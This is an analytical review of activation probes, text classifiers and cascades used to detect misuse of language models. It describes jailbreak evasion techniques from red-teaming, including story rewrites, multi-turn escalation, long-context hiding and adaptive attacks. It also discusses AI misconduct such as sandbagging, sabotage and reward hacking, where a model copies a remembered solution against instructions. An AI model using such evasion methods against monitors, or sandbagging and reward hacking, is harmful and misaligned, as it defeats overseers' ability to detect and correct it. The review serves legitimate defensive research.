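| If the policy changes | Usually new labels and retraining | New instructions for a prompted classifier, retraining for a fine-tuned one |
| What a reviewer gets | A score and the tokens that raised it | A score, and a written reason if the operator asks for one |

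An input classifier assesses a request before the model answers it, while an exchange classifier assesses the request and answer together. In Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, switching to an exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by human testers by more than half but raised compute by 50%. A probe that scores the answer can draw on both the request and the answer with almost no extra compute, because the activations at each token of the answer also reflect the prompt.

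Text classifiers can be expensive. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the ones Anthropic described in 2025 added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Checking every exchange with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of the service.

Probes require access to a model's activations, which many operators do not have. A company that builds a product on somebody else's model through an API receives only text, so it can add a text classifier but not a probe. The model's developer and anyone who runs an open model can add either.

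A probe also depends on the model whose activations it was trained on. Tsatsos found that after the model was trained further, probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, but their false alarm rates changed. Developers have to train a new probe for an unrelated model, whose activations may have a different number of dimensions.

Prompted classifiers are easier to update than probes when a policy changes. In the Iris study, the prompted classifiers were given the policy as 42 detailed criteria with examples, so an operator could change a criterion by editing the text. Changing what Iris detects would mean relabelling conversations and retraining the probe. Its developers hope to build probes that accept a new policy as an instruction, but have not yet done so. GAVEL's rules offer some of this flexibility, as long as the new policy needs only concepts that the detector already detects.

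A reviewer deciding whether to suspend an account needs a reason as well as a score. A language model can write a reason for its verdict, but this requires extra output, and the stated reason may not be what produced the score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The researchers used the method to audit models, including Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Explaining a probe's misuse alerts would be a new use for it.

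### Google's tests on Gemini prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compared probes and text classifiers on deciding from a user's prompt whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The text classifiers were Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Flash and Pro, each given the same detection prompt. Eight other detection prompts did not significantly improve the classifiers' performance. None of the monitors received the model's answer, so the results apply only to input monitoring.

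Every test set differed from the data used to train the probes and set their thresholds. The ordinary test prompts were all about coding and came from a different Google product than the training data. The validation prompts used to set the thresholds had nothing to do with coding. The harmless security questions, or hard negatives, included a request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked.

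The long prompts were the biggest change, since the selected probe had not been trained on any. The researchers surrounded an ordinary coding request with the contents of open-source software projects until the prompt approached Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. For the long attacks, they put a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last project.

Three other sets tested ways of hiding an attack. In one, a conversation began innocently and became malicious over several turns. In another, the researchers applied known jailbreaks to harmful prompts, for instance by adding a string of characters. For the third, which they call adaptive red teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story, and another model checked that the response was still harmful. Despite the name, Gemini rewrote each attack only once, without feedback. An earlier version of the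 method used feedback on whether prompts had succeeded to revise them, but it was not significantly better.

The researchers compared the monitors using a weighted average of their error rates. False positives on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on harmless security questions 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are in real traffic. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks in one test set, and a monitor can miss two-fifths of one kind of attack and still have a weighted error below 3%.

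The selected probe in the table is the max-of-rolling-means attention probe. The mean linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt.

| | Flash | Pro | Flash Lite | Selected probe | Mean linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.23% | 0.5% |
| Security questions | 14.09% | 6.71% | 25.50% | 6.71% | 11.41% |
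| Security conversations | 19.67% | 13.11% | 14.75% | 11.48% | 8.20% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | | |
| Short | 8.58% | 16.01% | 11.37% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Long | 6.06% | 13.42% | 55.41% | 3.03% | 99.13% |
| Over several turns | 13.51% | 20.85% | 27.41% | 26.25% | 63.32% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.74% | 10.64% | 10.64% | 2.41% | 70.48% |
| Adaptive red teaming | 20.65% | 33.87% | 41.76% | 42.46% | 47.56% |
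| **Weighted error** | 2.04% | 2.21% | 3.71% | 2.64% | 6.18% |

Flash and Pro had lower weighted errors than any of the 13 probes tested. The best probe had an error of 2.38%. It was an attention probe trained on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive. The paper claims that a variant of the selected probe outperformed all the language models, but its results give that variant an error of 2.50%, which is higher than Flash's or Pro's.

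The selected probe beat Flash Lite and came fairly close to Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of their cost. The error bars are wide and many overlap, so the exact order of the leading monitors is uncertain.

The selected probe and Flash differ far more in the individual rows than in the totals. The probe missed about a quarter as many known jailbreaks as Flash and half as many long attacks, and it raised fewer false alarms on security questions. Flash raised fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic and was better at recognising multi-turn attacks.

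Flash also missed 20.65% of the attacks rewritten as stories, compared with 42.46% for the selected probe. Only two probes missed fewer of these than Flash, but they flagged 14% and 44% of long ordinary prompts, which would make them unusable. A general language model may cope better with unfamiliar wording because its training covers much more than attack prompts. However, the researchers say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

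The design of the probe mattered at least as much as the choice between probes and text classifiers. The mean linear probe missed 99.13% of long attacks because the harmless text diluted its average. An ordinary attention probe trained without long prompts missed 87.88%. Training each probe from 100 random starting points and keeping the one with the lowest validation error helped much less than choosing a better architecture.

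### When the probe is unsure

The probe and Flash make different enough errors that combining them works better than using either alone. The researchers tested a cascade with two thresholds. With thresholds of −3 and +4, for example, the monitor would allow a prompt that scored −5, flag one that scored +6, and send one that scored +1 to Flash for a verdict.

The cascade, which sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone. The researchers estimate that such a cascade can outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Results got worse when Flash received more prompts than in the best cascade, presumably because its answers then replaced correct ones from the probe. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with Pro at every level of cost.

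The advantage over Flash alone is less certain than the saving. The confidence intervals overlap here too, and the researchers chose the best operating point using the test data, which tends to overstate performance. They consider this harmless because they varied only one setting.

### Iris and three language models

The Gemini tests covered single decisions about prompts. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Reflection AI's researchers tested whether monitors could find harmful requests and harmful assistance inside long sessions with software tools. They compared Iris with three language models prompted to act as classifiers: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each read a chunk of conversation with everything before it and scored the chunk from 0 to 100.

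The test set had 6,282 conversations, with 25,004 harmful chunks and 91,585 harmless ones. The researchers set each monitor's thresholds to flag about 5% of harmless validation conversations.

| | Harmful chunks flagged | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
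| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

Iris found 93.1% of the harmful chunks and Kimi K3 found 72.7%. Part of this gap exists because Iris also flagged more harmless chunks, but its partial AUROC was still higher, at 0.884 compared with 0.781 for Kimi K3.

On whole conversations, Iris led Kimi K3 by only 1.5 percentage points, little more than the margin of error. The harmful conversations contained about nine harmful chunks on average, and one alert is enough to catch a conversation. Missed chunks therefore matter less for choosing accounts to review than for stopping each harmful action. Iris's lead grew at a stricter setting, which allowed alerts in at most 1% of harmless validation conversations. There, Iris caught 80.2% of the harmful conversations, GLM 73.3% and Kimi K3 64.9%.

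All three language models were better at detecting harmful requests than harmful assistance. Kimi K3 detected 84.9% of the harmful requests but only 67.5% of the harmful assistance, while Iris detected 94.7% and 92.4%. In one simulated session, a user presented the destruction of a company's billing records as a routine step in closing an account. Iris flagged both the request and the model's attempt to carry it out. Kimi K3 scored them 55 and 50, below its thresholds of 63 and 73. The researchers had asked only for scores, so they could not tell why Kimi K3's were so low.

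### Was the comparison fair?

Iris received specialised training on more than a million chunks, labelled by the same procedure as the test set. It may therefore have learned some of that procedure's tendencies, including its mistakes, which would raise its score without making it a better monitor. The language models had no such training and had to apply the policy from written instructions, with little reasoning and one call per chunk, whereas the labelling procedure used several.

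The study did not include a language model fine-tuned on the same million chunks, which would have been a fairer comparison. Its results show that a specialised probe can outperform a general-purpose model on the probe's task, but not that activations are a better source of evidence than text.

Training data doesn't fully explain Iris's performance, however. An attention probe trained on the same chunks had a partial AUROC of 0.786, about the same as Kimi K3's, so Iris's recurrent design also contributed. The language models also had the advantage of seeing each complete chunk with its boundaries marked, while Iris had to score tokens as they arrived. A live text monitor would not know in advance where a chunk would end.

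### Single requests and ordinary coding

The researchers then tested the monitors on different material without changing the thresholds. They used 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques and 750 harmless security requests from CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta. Each request stood alone, unlike the long sessions Iris was trained on.

| | AUROC | Partial AUROC | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
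|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.962 | 0.867 | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.957 | 0.889 | 76.7% | 3.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.948 | 0.877 | 75.5% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.893 | 74.8% | 2.3% |

Iris had the highest AUROC, but all three language models had a higher partial AUROC than Iris, so the text classifiers did better on single requests at the low false positive rates an operator would accept. Their lead was small, and for Kimi K3 it was within the margin of error.

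The text classifiers also raised fewer false alarms in ordinary work. In 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, Iris flagged 18, DeepSeek three, Kimi K3 one and GLM none. The comparison was uneven because the language models judged each session as a whole, with separate thresholds for whole sessions, while Iris scored every token and so had far more chances to make a mistake. Even so, Iris's rate would mean about 5,600 interruptions per million sessions.

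### Replayed attacks

To test with successful jailbreaks, the researchers used recorded attacks by Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that adapts to the responses it gets. Shade had made 15,507 attempts to obtain 88 kinds of harmful behaviour from Beam, the model that Iris monitors, and succeeded 1,282 times (8.27%).

When the researchers replayed the successful attacks, Iris flagged 1,171 before Beam's answer began and another 24 during the answer. It missed 87, or 0.56% of all attempts. Acting only on the alerts before the answer would have raised that share to 0.72%, so nearly all of the benefit came from reading the request and the conversation before it.

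Shade had adapted to Beam but not to Iris, because the probe was not running during the attacks. An attacker facing the probe could see which attempts it blocked and change the wording until one got through. Even without such feedback, Shade had at least one unflagged success for 16 of the 88 behaviours, compared with 77 against Beam alone. The 0.56% therefore measures how many existing attacks Iris would intercept, and a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

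### Arithmetic and actual costs

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, which takes about 208 billion operations, roughly 300,000 times as many as Iris needs. The language models in the study also had to reprocess some of the earlier conversation for every chunk.

Savings in a working service are smaller than this ratio suggests. With 64 simultaneous users, the median response took 3.16 seconds to complete without Iris, 3.72 seconds when Iris shared one of the model's four processors, and 3.50 seconds when it had a fifth processor to itself. The fifth processor almost eliminated the loss of total output, but output per processor fell by about 20%, compared with about 5% when Iris shared one. An operator who can accept the extra delay would therefore spend less by sharing a processor.

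The researchers did not run this benchmark with a text classifier. The 23% overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers gives some idea of the difference, but it comes from another service and is a measure of added computation, not lost output.

### Letting the model assess its own conversation

Anthropic's self-assessment method, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), detects misuse without running a second model or using a probe. After each of Claude's responses, the software adds a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports whether the user's request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence explanation.

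This takes little extra computation because a language model stores intermediate results for every token it has processed, in the KV cache. Claude can reuse these results, so it only has to process the new instruction and write a short assessment, while a separate classifier has to read the whole conversation from the beginning. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the added computation at under 2% on production traffic.

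On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false positive rate. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, so misuse that both monitors missed does not lower the detection rate, and misuse that only self-assessment caught counts as a false positive. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

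According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained Claude to do this well, first on assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate assessments. When the researchers left all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, recall on the missing category hardly fell. This is an advantage over the circuit breakers and simple probes that did badly on harms or datasets missing from their training. However, the method needs a capable model. In a test of four model sizes, recall ranged from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest.

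Self-assessment can also take account of permission. For example, an operator can add to the instruction that a user is authorised to look for weaknesses in a particular piece of open-source software. Claude then allows work on that software and continues to flag attacks on anything else. The operator still has to verify that the permission is genuine, but does not have to retrain anything, whereas a probe might need retraining.

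The assessment comes after the response, so it is badly suited to stopping harm in progress. When Anthropic tested it as a live block, it reduced the attack success rate only from 79% to 54%. 凤凰网 attributes this to attackers seeing which messages triggered the block and trying new versions. Iris's much larger reduction came from a replay, in which the attacker had no such feedback. The tests used different models and attacks, so they don't show which monitor is better, but they are a reason not to rely on replays.

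Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, so users can't tell when it has flagged them. Every night its software groups the flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to the safety team. In one case this revealed that a single API customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

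The main objection, which O'Shei (2026) raises in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, is that a jailbreak that has just persuaded a model to cooperate may also affect its assessment, because the same weights do both jobs. This is plausible, but O'Shei offers no experiment to support it. Separate classifiers are not completely isolated either, since they read the same manipulative text. But they have different weights and can be instructed to treat the conversation only as material to judge, as the Iris study's classifiers were.

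Probes have a similar weakness, because an attack that changes the model's activations also changes the probe's input. But a probe can still give a high score when the model has been persuaded, as the 2023 reading vector did on Vicuna's jailbroken prompts. O'Shei expects operators to keep the model's assessment for subtle misuse that develops over many turns, and to pair it with fixed controls that the model can't get around by persuasion.

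## How are activation monitors and text classifiers combined in practice?

Activation monitors and text classifiers are usually combined in a cascade, in which a probe scores every exchange using little extra computation and a text classifier checks only those the probe flags. The best-documented example, described by Cunningham and colleagues in January 2026, is used to detect requests to Anthropic's Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cascades suit this task because harmful requests are rare, so most alerts from a single monitor would concern innocent users.

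### Why rare harm calls for two stages

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful, and that a single monitor has 93% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 93 harmful exchanges and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 9% of its alerts are correct. This share is the monitor's precision, and it depends on how common harm is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

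Here $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false positive rate. When harm is this rare, the false positive rate matters most. Perfect recall would add seven correct alerts, while halving the false positive rate would remove 500 false ones.

Now suppose the operator uses two stages. The first has 98% recall and a false positive rate of 5%, and the second has 95% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the results are:

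| | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single monitor | 93 | 1,000 | 9% |
| First stage of cascade | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| After second stage | 93 | 50 | 65% |

The first stage would be unusable alone, because it would block one harmless exchange in 20. In a cascade, its mistakes mostly lead to extra computation. The cascade catches as many harmful exchanges as the single monitor, with a twentieth of the false alarms, and the computationally intensive second stage processes only 5% of the traffic. If a person needed ten minutes to review each alert, reviewing the single monitor's alerts would take about 182 hours and the cascade's about 24.

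This arrangement can also use a monitor that detects only dangerous-sounding topics. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 began with a fast topic classifier and ran a more compute-intensive check only on content in high-risk areas such as biology. A topic classifier used alone would block too many legitimate questions from biologists, but in this arrangement it only sends those questions for a second check, which makes the system less efficient.

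### When both stages make the same mistakes

The figure of 50 false alarms is optimistic. The second stage's false positive rate of 0.1% applies to ordinary traffic, but in a cascade this stage reads only exchanges that the first stage has flagged. Many of these will be harmless questions about toxins or malware, which are also the most likely to mislead the second stage. The table shows how the result changes if the second stage does worse on this harder traffic:

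| Second stage's false positive rate on escalated exchanges | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent errors) | 50 | 65% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 27% |
| 2% | 1,000 | 9% |

In the last row, the first stage flags every harmless exchange that the second stage would flag. The cascade therefore raises as many false alarms as the second stage would alone, and its only benefit is that it uses less computation.

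A cascade misses a harmful exchange if either stage misses it, so it misses fewer in total when both stages would miss the same ones. The first stage misses two of the 100 harmful exchanges and the second would miss five, so the cascade misses about seven if the errors are independent. If the second stage would also miss the first stage's two, the total falls to five.

These calculations assume that attackers don't adapt to the monitor. An attacker needs to evade only one stage, and the first stage, which uses less compute, may be easier to evade. The operator can lower the first stage's threshold to make evasion harder, but this sends more traffic to the second stage.

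### From two separate classifiers to a cascade

Anthropic's 2025 system used one text classifier to check the user's prompt and another to check the model's answer without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that some attacks hid the request from the first classifier, while others disguised the answer so that it looked harmless without the request.

Such disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under another. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expected attackers to find disguises that preserved more of the model's ability.

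They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes, with the prompt still in its context. They used their input classifier for this without any special training. That classifier was fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model than the old output classifier, which explains the 50% increase in compute.

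Human testers then tried to break each system for cash rewards. They looked for a single jailbreak that would obtain detailed answers to eight questions about these weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained at least six answers, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unprotected model's answer. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old system and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 obtained all eight answers and took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two against the exchange classifier also obtained all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

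To reduce the cost, the researchers next built a cascade from two exchange classifiers. The second stage was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first was a model about a third as large and as expensive. They set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. If reading an exchange with the second classifier costs 1, the average cost of the cascade is roughly

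$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The first stage accounts for 77% of this, because it reads everything.

The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. A newer classifier model and more efficient software accounted for a threefold reduction, and the two-stage design for a further factor of about 1.8. Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, but no tester obtained all eight answers at the required level of detail. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

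### Replacing the first stage with a probe

A probe is an obvious replacement for a first stage that uses most of the compute. Anthropic reported in 2025 that probes worked well as a first stage but still needed testing against attackers who adapt. Cunningham and colleagues began with a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work they had never used to train a classifier. They set every monitor's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

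On this set, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4 did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku 4.5. The probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Monitors with equal false positive rates on general conversation can therefore differ in how often they flag scientists' harmless requests.

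The researchers then removed or changed parts of the probe to see which ones mattered:

- Without smoothing and softmax weighting, the probe let the most attacks through. Adding either one helped, and using both worked best.
- A smoothing window of about 16 tokens worked best. Much shorter and much longer windows both did worse.
- A loss that moved gradually during training from ordinary token probabilities to the highest probability so far let more attacks through than the softmax loss.

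These results support the probe's design on weapons-related attacks. The researchers shortened the exchanges to 20,000 tokens for this analysis, so it is weak evidence about much longer sessions.

### Averaging the probe with the text classifier

A cascade can use the probe only to decide which exchanges get a second check, or it can also let the probe's score count towards the final verdict. Cunningham and colleagues found that a weighted average of the probe's and text classifier's scores stopped more attacks than either monitor alone. It also stopped more than an average of the two text classifiers' scores, which takes more compute.

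Averaging works best when the two monitors make different errors. If the errors in both scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, an equal average has error variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging halves the variance when the errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$) but doesn't reduce it when they are identical ($\rho = 1$). The researchers compared how the monitors ranked the jailbreak attempts using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than those from the two text classifiers.

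The researchers conclude that the probe uses signals that complement the text classifier's. This is plausible, since the two had similar training data but different inputs. But the test doesn't identify the signals, and the architectures also differ. A lower rank correlation doesn't necessarily mean more independent mistakes, because it reflects the whole ranking and not just the cases near the threshold.

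The final system computes

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

for exchanges that the probe escalates, where each $z$ is a logit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system escalates an exchange when the probe scores above −2 and blocks it when the combined score is above 0:

| Exchange | Probe | Text classifier | Combined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
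| Harmful, but ambiguous to the probe | −1 | +3 | +0.8 | Blocked |
| Harmless question about toxins | +3 | −5 | −0.6 | Allowed |
| Harmful, but missed by the probe | −3 | Not run | – | Allowed |

The text classifier corrects the probe in the first two rows but does not run in the third. If it had run and given the exchange a score of +6, the combined score would have been +1.05 and the system would have blocked it.

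### The production system

The complete system uses a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a text classifier based on Haiku 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues tested it from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where a monitor runs on live traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all queries.

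The probe uses almost no compute, so the average compute depends mainly on the escalation rate. It is about 0.055 of a Haiku check, compared with 0.43 for the cascade of two text classifiers, which is an eightfold saving. Together with the earlier threefold and 1.8-fold savings, this reduces compute about 40-fold relative to the single exchange classifier. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the old pair of classifiers, which used less compute than the exchange classifier.

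Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no jailbreak that obtained all eight answers at the required level of detail. This tested the probe much better than the fixed set did, because the testers were attacking the system that contained the probe.

The LessWrong post *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now deploy cascades that start with a probe. Google's tests had favoured a cascade.

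### How strong is the evidence?

The savings in computation are convincing, because they follow from simple arithmetic and a measured escalation rate. The claim that this is the most robust of the four systems is much less certain. The intervals in the table are 95% ranges, calculated by treating each discovery as an independent random event:

| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier | Two text stages | Probe and text classifier |
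|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | Sonnet 3.7 | Opus 4 | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 | 569,000 | 198,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Rate per million attempts | 18.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| 95% interval | 10–32 | 1–32 | 3–21 | 0.1–28 |
| Refusals in production | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 | 27.8 | 3.5 |

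All four intervals overlap. At the old system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and at the rate of the cascade with two text stages, 1.7. Finding only one is therefore weak evidence of an improvement over the old system and almost no evidence of an improvement over that cascade. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because one skilled tester may find several related attacks, which makes discoveries less regular than this calculation assumes.

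The tests also used three different Claude models, though the researchers argue that this matters little because earlier work found that robustness comes mainly from the classifier. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and stopped deducting attempts from testers' credits. They also gave testers sample questions and the criteria for judging answers, which improved submissions and should have made those two tests harder to withstand. But free access may have encouraged more casual attempts, which would lower the rate per attempt.

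Cunningham and colleagues compare their new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its classifiers in 2025. But their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of that improvement came before the probe. The new system also refused slightly more traffic than the two systems just before it.

The 0.05% refusal rate includes some correct refusals, so it isn't a false positive rate either. If only 100 in a million requests were harmful, at most 100 of the 500 refusals could be correct and at least 400 would be mistakes. The true share of harmful traffic is unknown, so the system's precision is unknown too.

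The offline results may also favour the combination. The researchers chose each pair's weights to minimise attack success on the same exchanges they used to report it. This probably had only a small effect, because they did the same for the pair of text classifiers, and equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and text classifier. A greater concern is that the testers who produced the fixed attacks were not trying to evade this probe. If they were trying to evade text classifiers, the comparison would make the probe look stronger than it is.

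### Probes at OpenAI and Goodfire

OpenAI and Goodfire described their own misuse monitors in the autumn of 2026. Makelov, Xu and colleagues presented OpenAI's monitor in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment* in November. According to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, it uses a small neural network to transform the activation at each token, then an attention probe to combine the results across tokens. Each training label covers one turn of the conversation.

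OpenAI's probe also includes a decay, which presumably makes older tokens count for less. The attention probe tested in the Iris paper has no decay, so it keeps averaging over everything since the session began. It caught 81.1% of harmful single requests from CyberSecEval, compared with 78.7% for Iris, at similar false positive rates. But it flagged 1.62% of ordinary coding sessions, nearly three times as many as Iris, which suggests that a decay might help. The probe was not an attempt to reproduce OpenAI's, so these figures don't measure how well OpenAI's probe works.

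Lubana, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire built monitors for cyber misuse of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and described them in October in *Training and deploying production cyber monitors on Kimi K3*. To score every token, Goodfire has to run its probes inside the software that serves the model, and it has not released that software openly. Reflection AI has published instructions for adding Iris to two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, which begins to fill the gap Khatri identified between research tools and live services. Goodfire's work shows that a company can monitor a model it did not develop if it has access to the activations.

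Better probes might eventually make a second stage unnecessary. Reflection AI designed Iris to be accurate enough without one. At its stricter setting, Iris caught 80% of harmful test conversations and flagged 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions. At those rates, a million sessions of which 100 were harmful would produce about 80 correct alerts and 900 false ones. An operator who wanted to suspend accounts because of an alert would still need a second check.

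### What happens after an alert

The right threshold depends on what the software does when a score crosses it. The main responses differ in what a false alarm costs:

| Response | What happens | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | A costlier monitor checks the exchange | Computation and perhaps a short delay |
| Refuse | The user receives a refusal instead of an answer | A lost answer |
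| Stop | The software cuts off the answer or blocks an agent's next action | A partial answer or an unfinished task |
| Review | A person or an investigating model examines the conversation later | Reviewers' time and the user's privacy |

An operator can attach several actions to one score, for example escalating at a low threshold and stopping the answer at a high one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate protections, alongside training models to behave well and running them in isolated environments.

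A refusal works best when the alert comes before the answer begins, because the user has seen nothing harmful yet. The software can block the request or steer the model towards a safe response. Steering requires a score that can fall once the model refuses, as Iris's score is designed to do. The Anthropic system is stricter, since a single flag blocks the rest of the answer.

The software must stop an agent before its next tool call runs, because cutting off the text afterwards will not restore a deleted file. It can block the call and have the model generate a different one.

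Thresholds for long tasks need particular care because a low flag rate per call can still flag most episodes. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that scores each call by an agent that may give in and leak information. At a nominal flag rate of 5% of calls, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. The figure would have been about 69% if the flags were independent, but they clustered in the same episodes. A 5% rate may be acceptable if each flag sends one call for review, but halting the agent at each flag would interrupt most episodes.

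The researchers therefore set a second threshold that halted at most one in 20 of the episodes in which the agent refused to leak. The probe then caught only 10 of 38 leaking episodes by the first leak. The best pair of monitors caught nine, so adding a second monitor does not always help, though a one-episode difference is too small to show that it hurts.

A developer can wait to review an account until it has triggered several alerts, as in Anthropic's self-assessment method. Delayed review gives an attacker less feedback than a visible refusal, but it does not prevent the first harmful answer. It can also expose innocent users' conversations to scrutiny. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes monitoring as surveillance of users and therefore treats false positives as an ethical question. OpenAI uses more stages for its own agents, starting with probes, followed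 by a model-based reviewer, an automated investigation and a human response.

All of these responses depend on the surrounding software working correctly. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and testing that bugs in that software could create effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. They recommend testing the whole system and continuing to use human attackers, because developers who rely on synthetic tests may build a system that does well only on those tests.

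### Do providers deploy representation rerouting?

Gray Swan is the clearest example of a company that has deployed rerouting, since its Cygnet model included circuit breakers. Anthropic's production system does not include rerouting, which Cunningham and colleagues mention only as related research. OpenAI does not list rerouting among the layers of its internal monitoring. Companies do not disclose every safeguard, so Anthropic or OpenAI could still be using it.

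Because harm is rare, providers have a practical reason to prefer a cascade. Rerouting disrupts a model's response immediately, with no second stage to correct a mistake. In the 2024 tests, rerouting raised Llama's refusals of ordinary chatbot requests from 2.2% to 6.2%, whereas Anthropic's cascade would have refused 0.05% of its production traffic. The gap is large, although the models and traffic differ and better training data has since reduced over-refusal in some rerouted models.

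Rerouting is also harder to test safely. An operator can run a probe for a month without acting on its alerts, count them, and adjust the threshold before the probe affects any user. Testing a rerouted model on the same traffic would require either generating a second answer to every request or giving users the altered model's answers.

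## Can activation monitors catch misconduct that no user asked for?

Activation monitors have detected deception, sabotage and reward hacking in experiments, but in most of them the researchers had built the misconduct into the model or the prompt. Reward hacking is the main exception, because it has become common enough to study without inducing it. OpenAI already runs probes on its own agents and uses other monitors to follow up on the alerts.

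Probes for misuse in products have an easier target, because misuse normally shows in the text.

### Why the labels are harder

Anyone who reads a request for a nerve agent can label it harmful. A false statement is harder to label, because the model that wrote it might be lying, mistaken or playing a part. Similarly, a security hole in a program could be deliberate or accidental. AISI's *Why we're working on white box control* gives the example of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test. Sandbagging can look just like honest error, even to a monitor that reads the whole chain of thought.

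Reward hacking can still produce a correct result. In one form that Goodfire found, the model copies a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently. The code may pass every test, and a reviewer who sees only the code cannot tell how the model arrived at it.

Researchers therefore have to get their labels from something other than the output, and each method has its own weakness:

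| Where the misconduct comes from | What the label rests on | What else a probe might detect |
|---|---|---|
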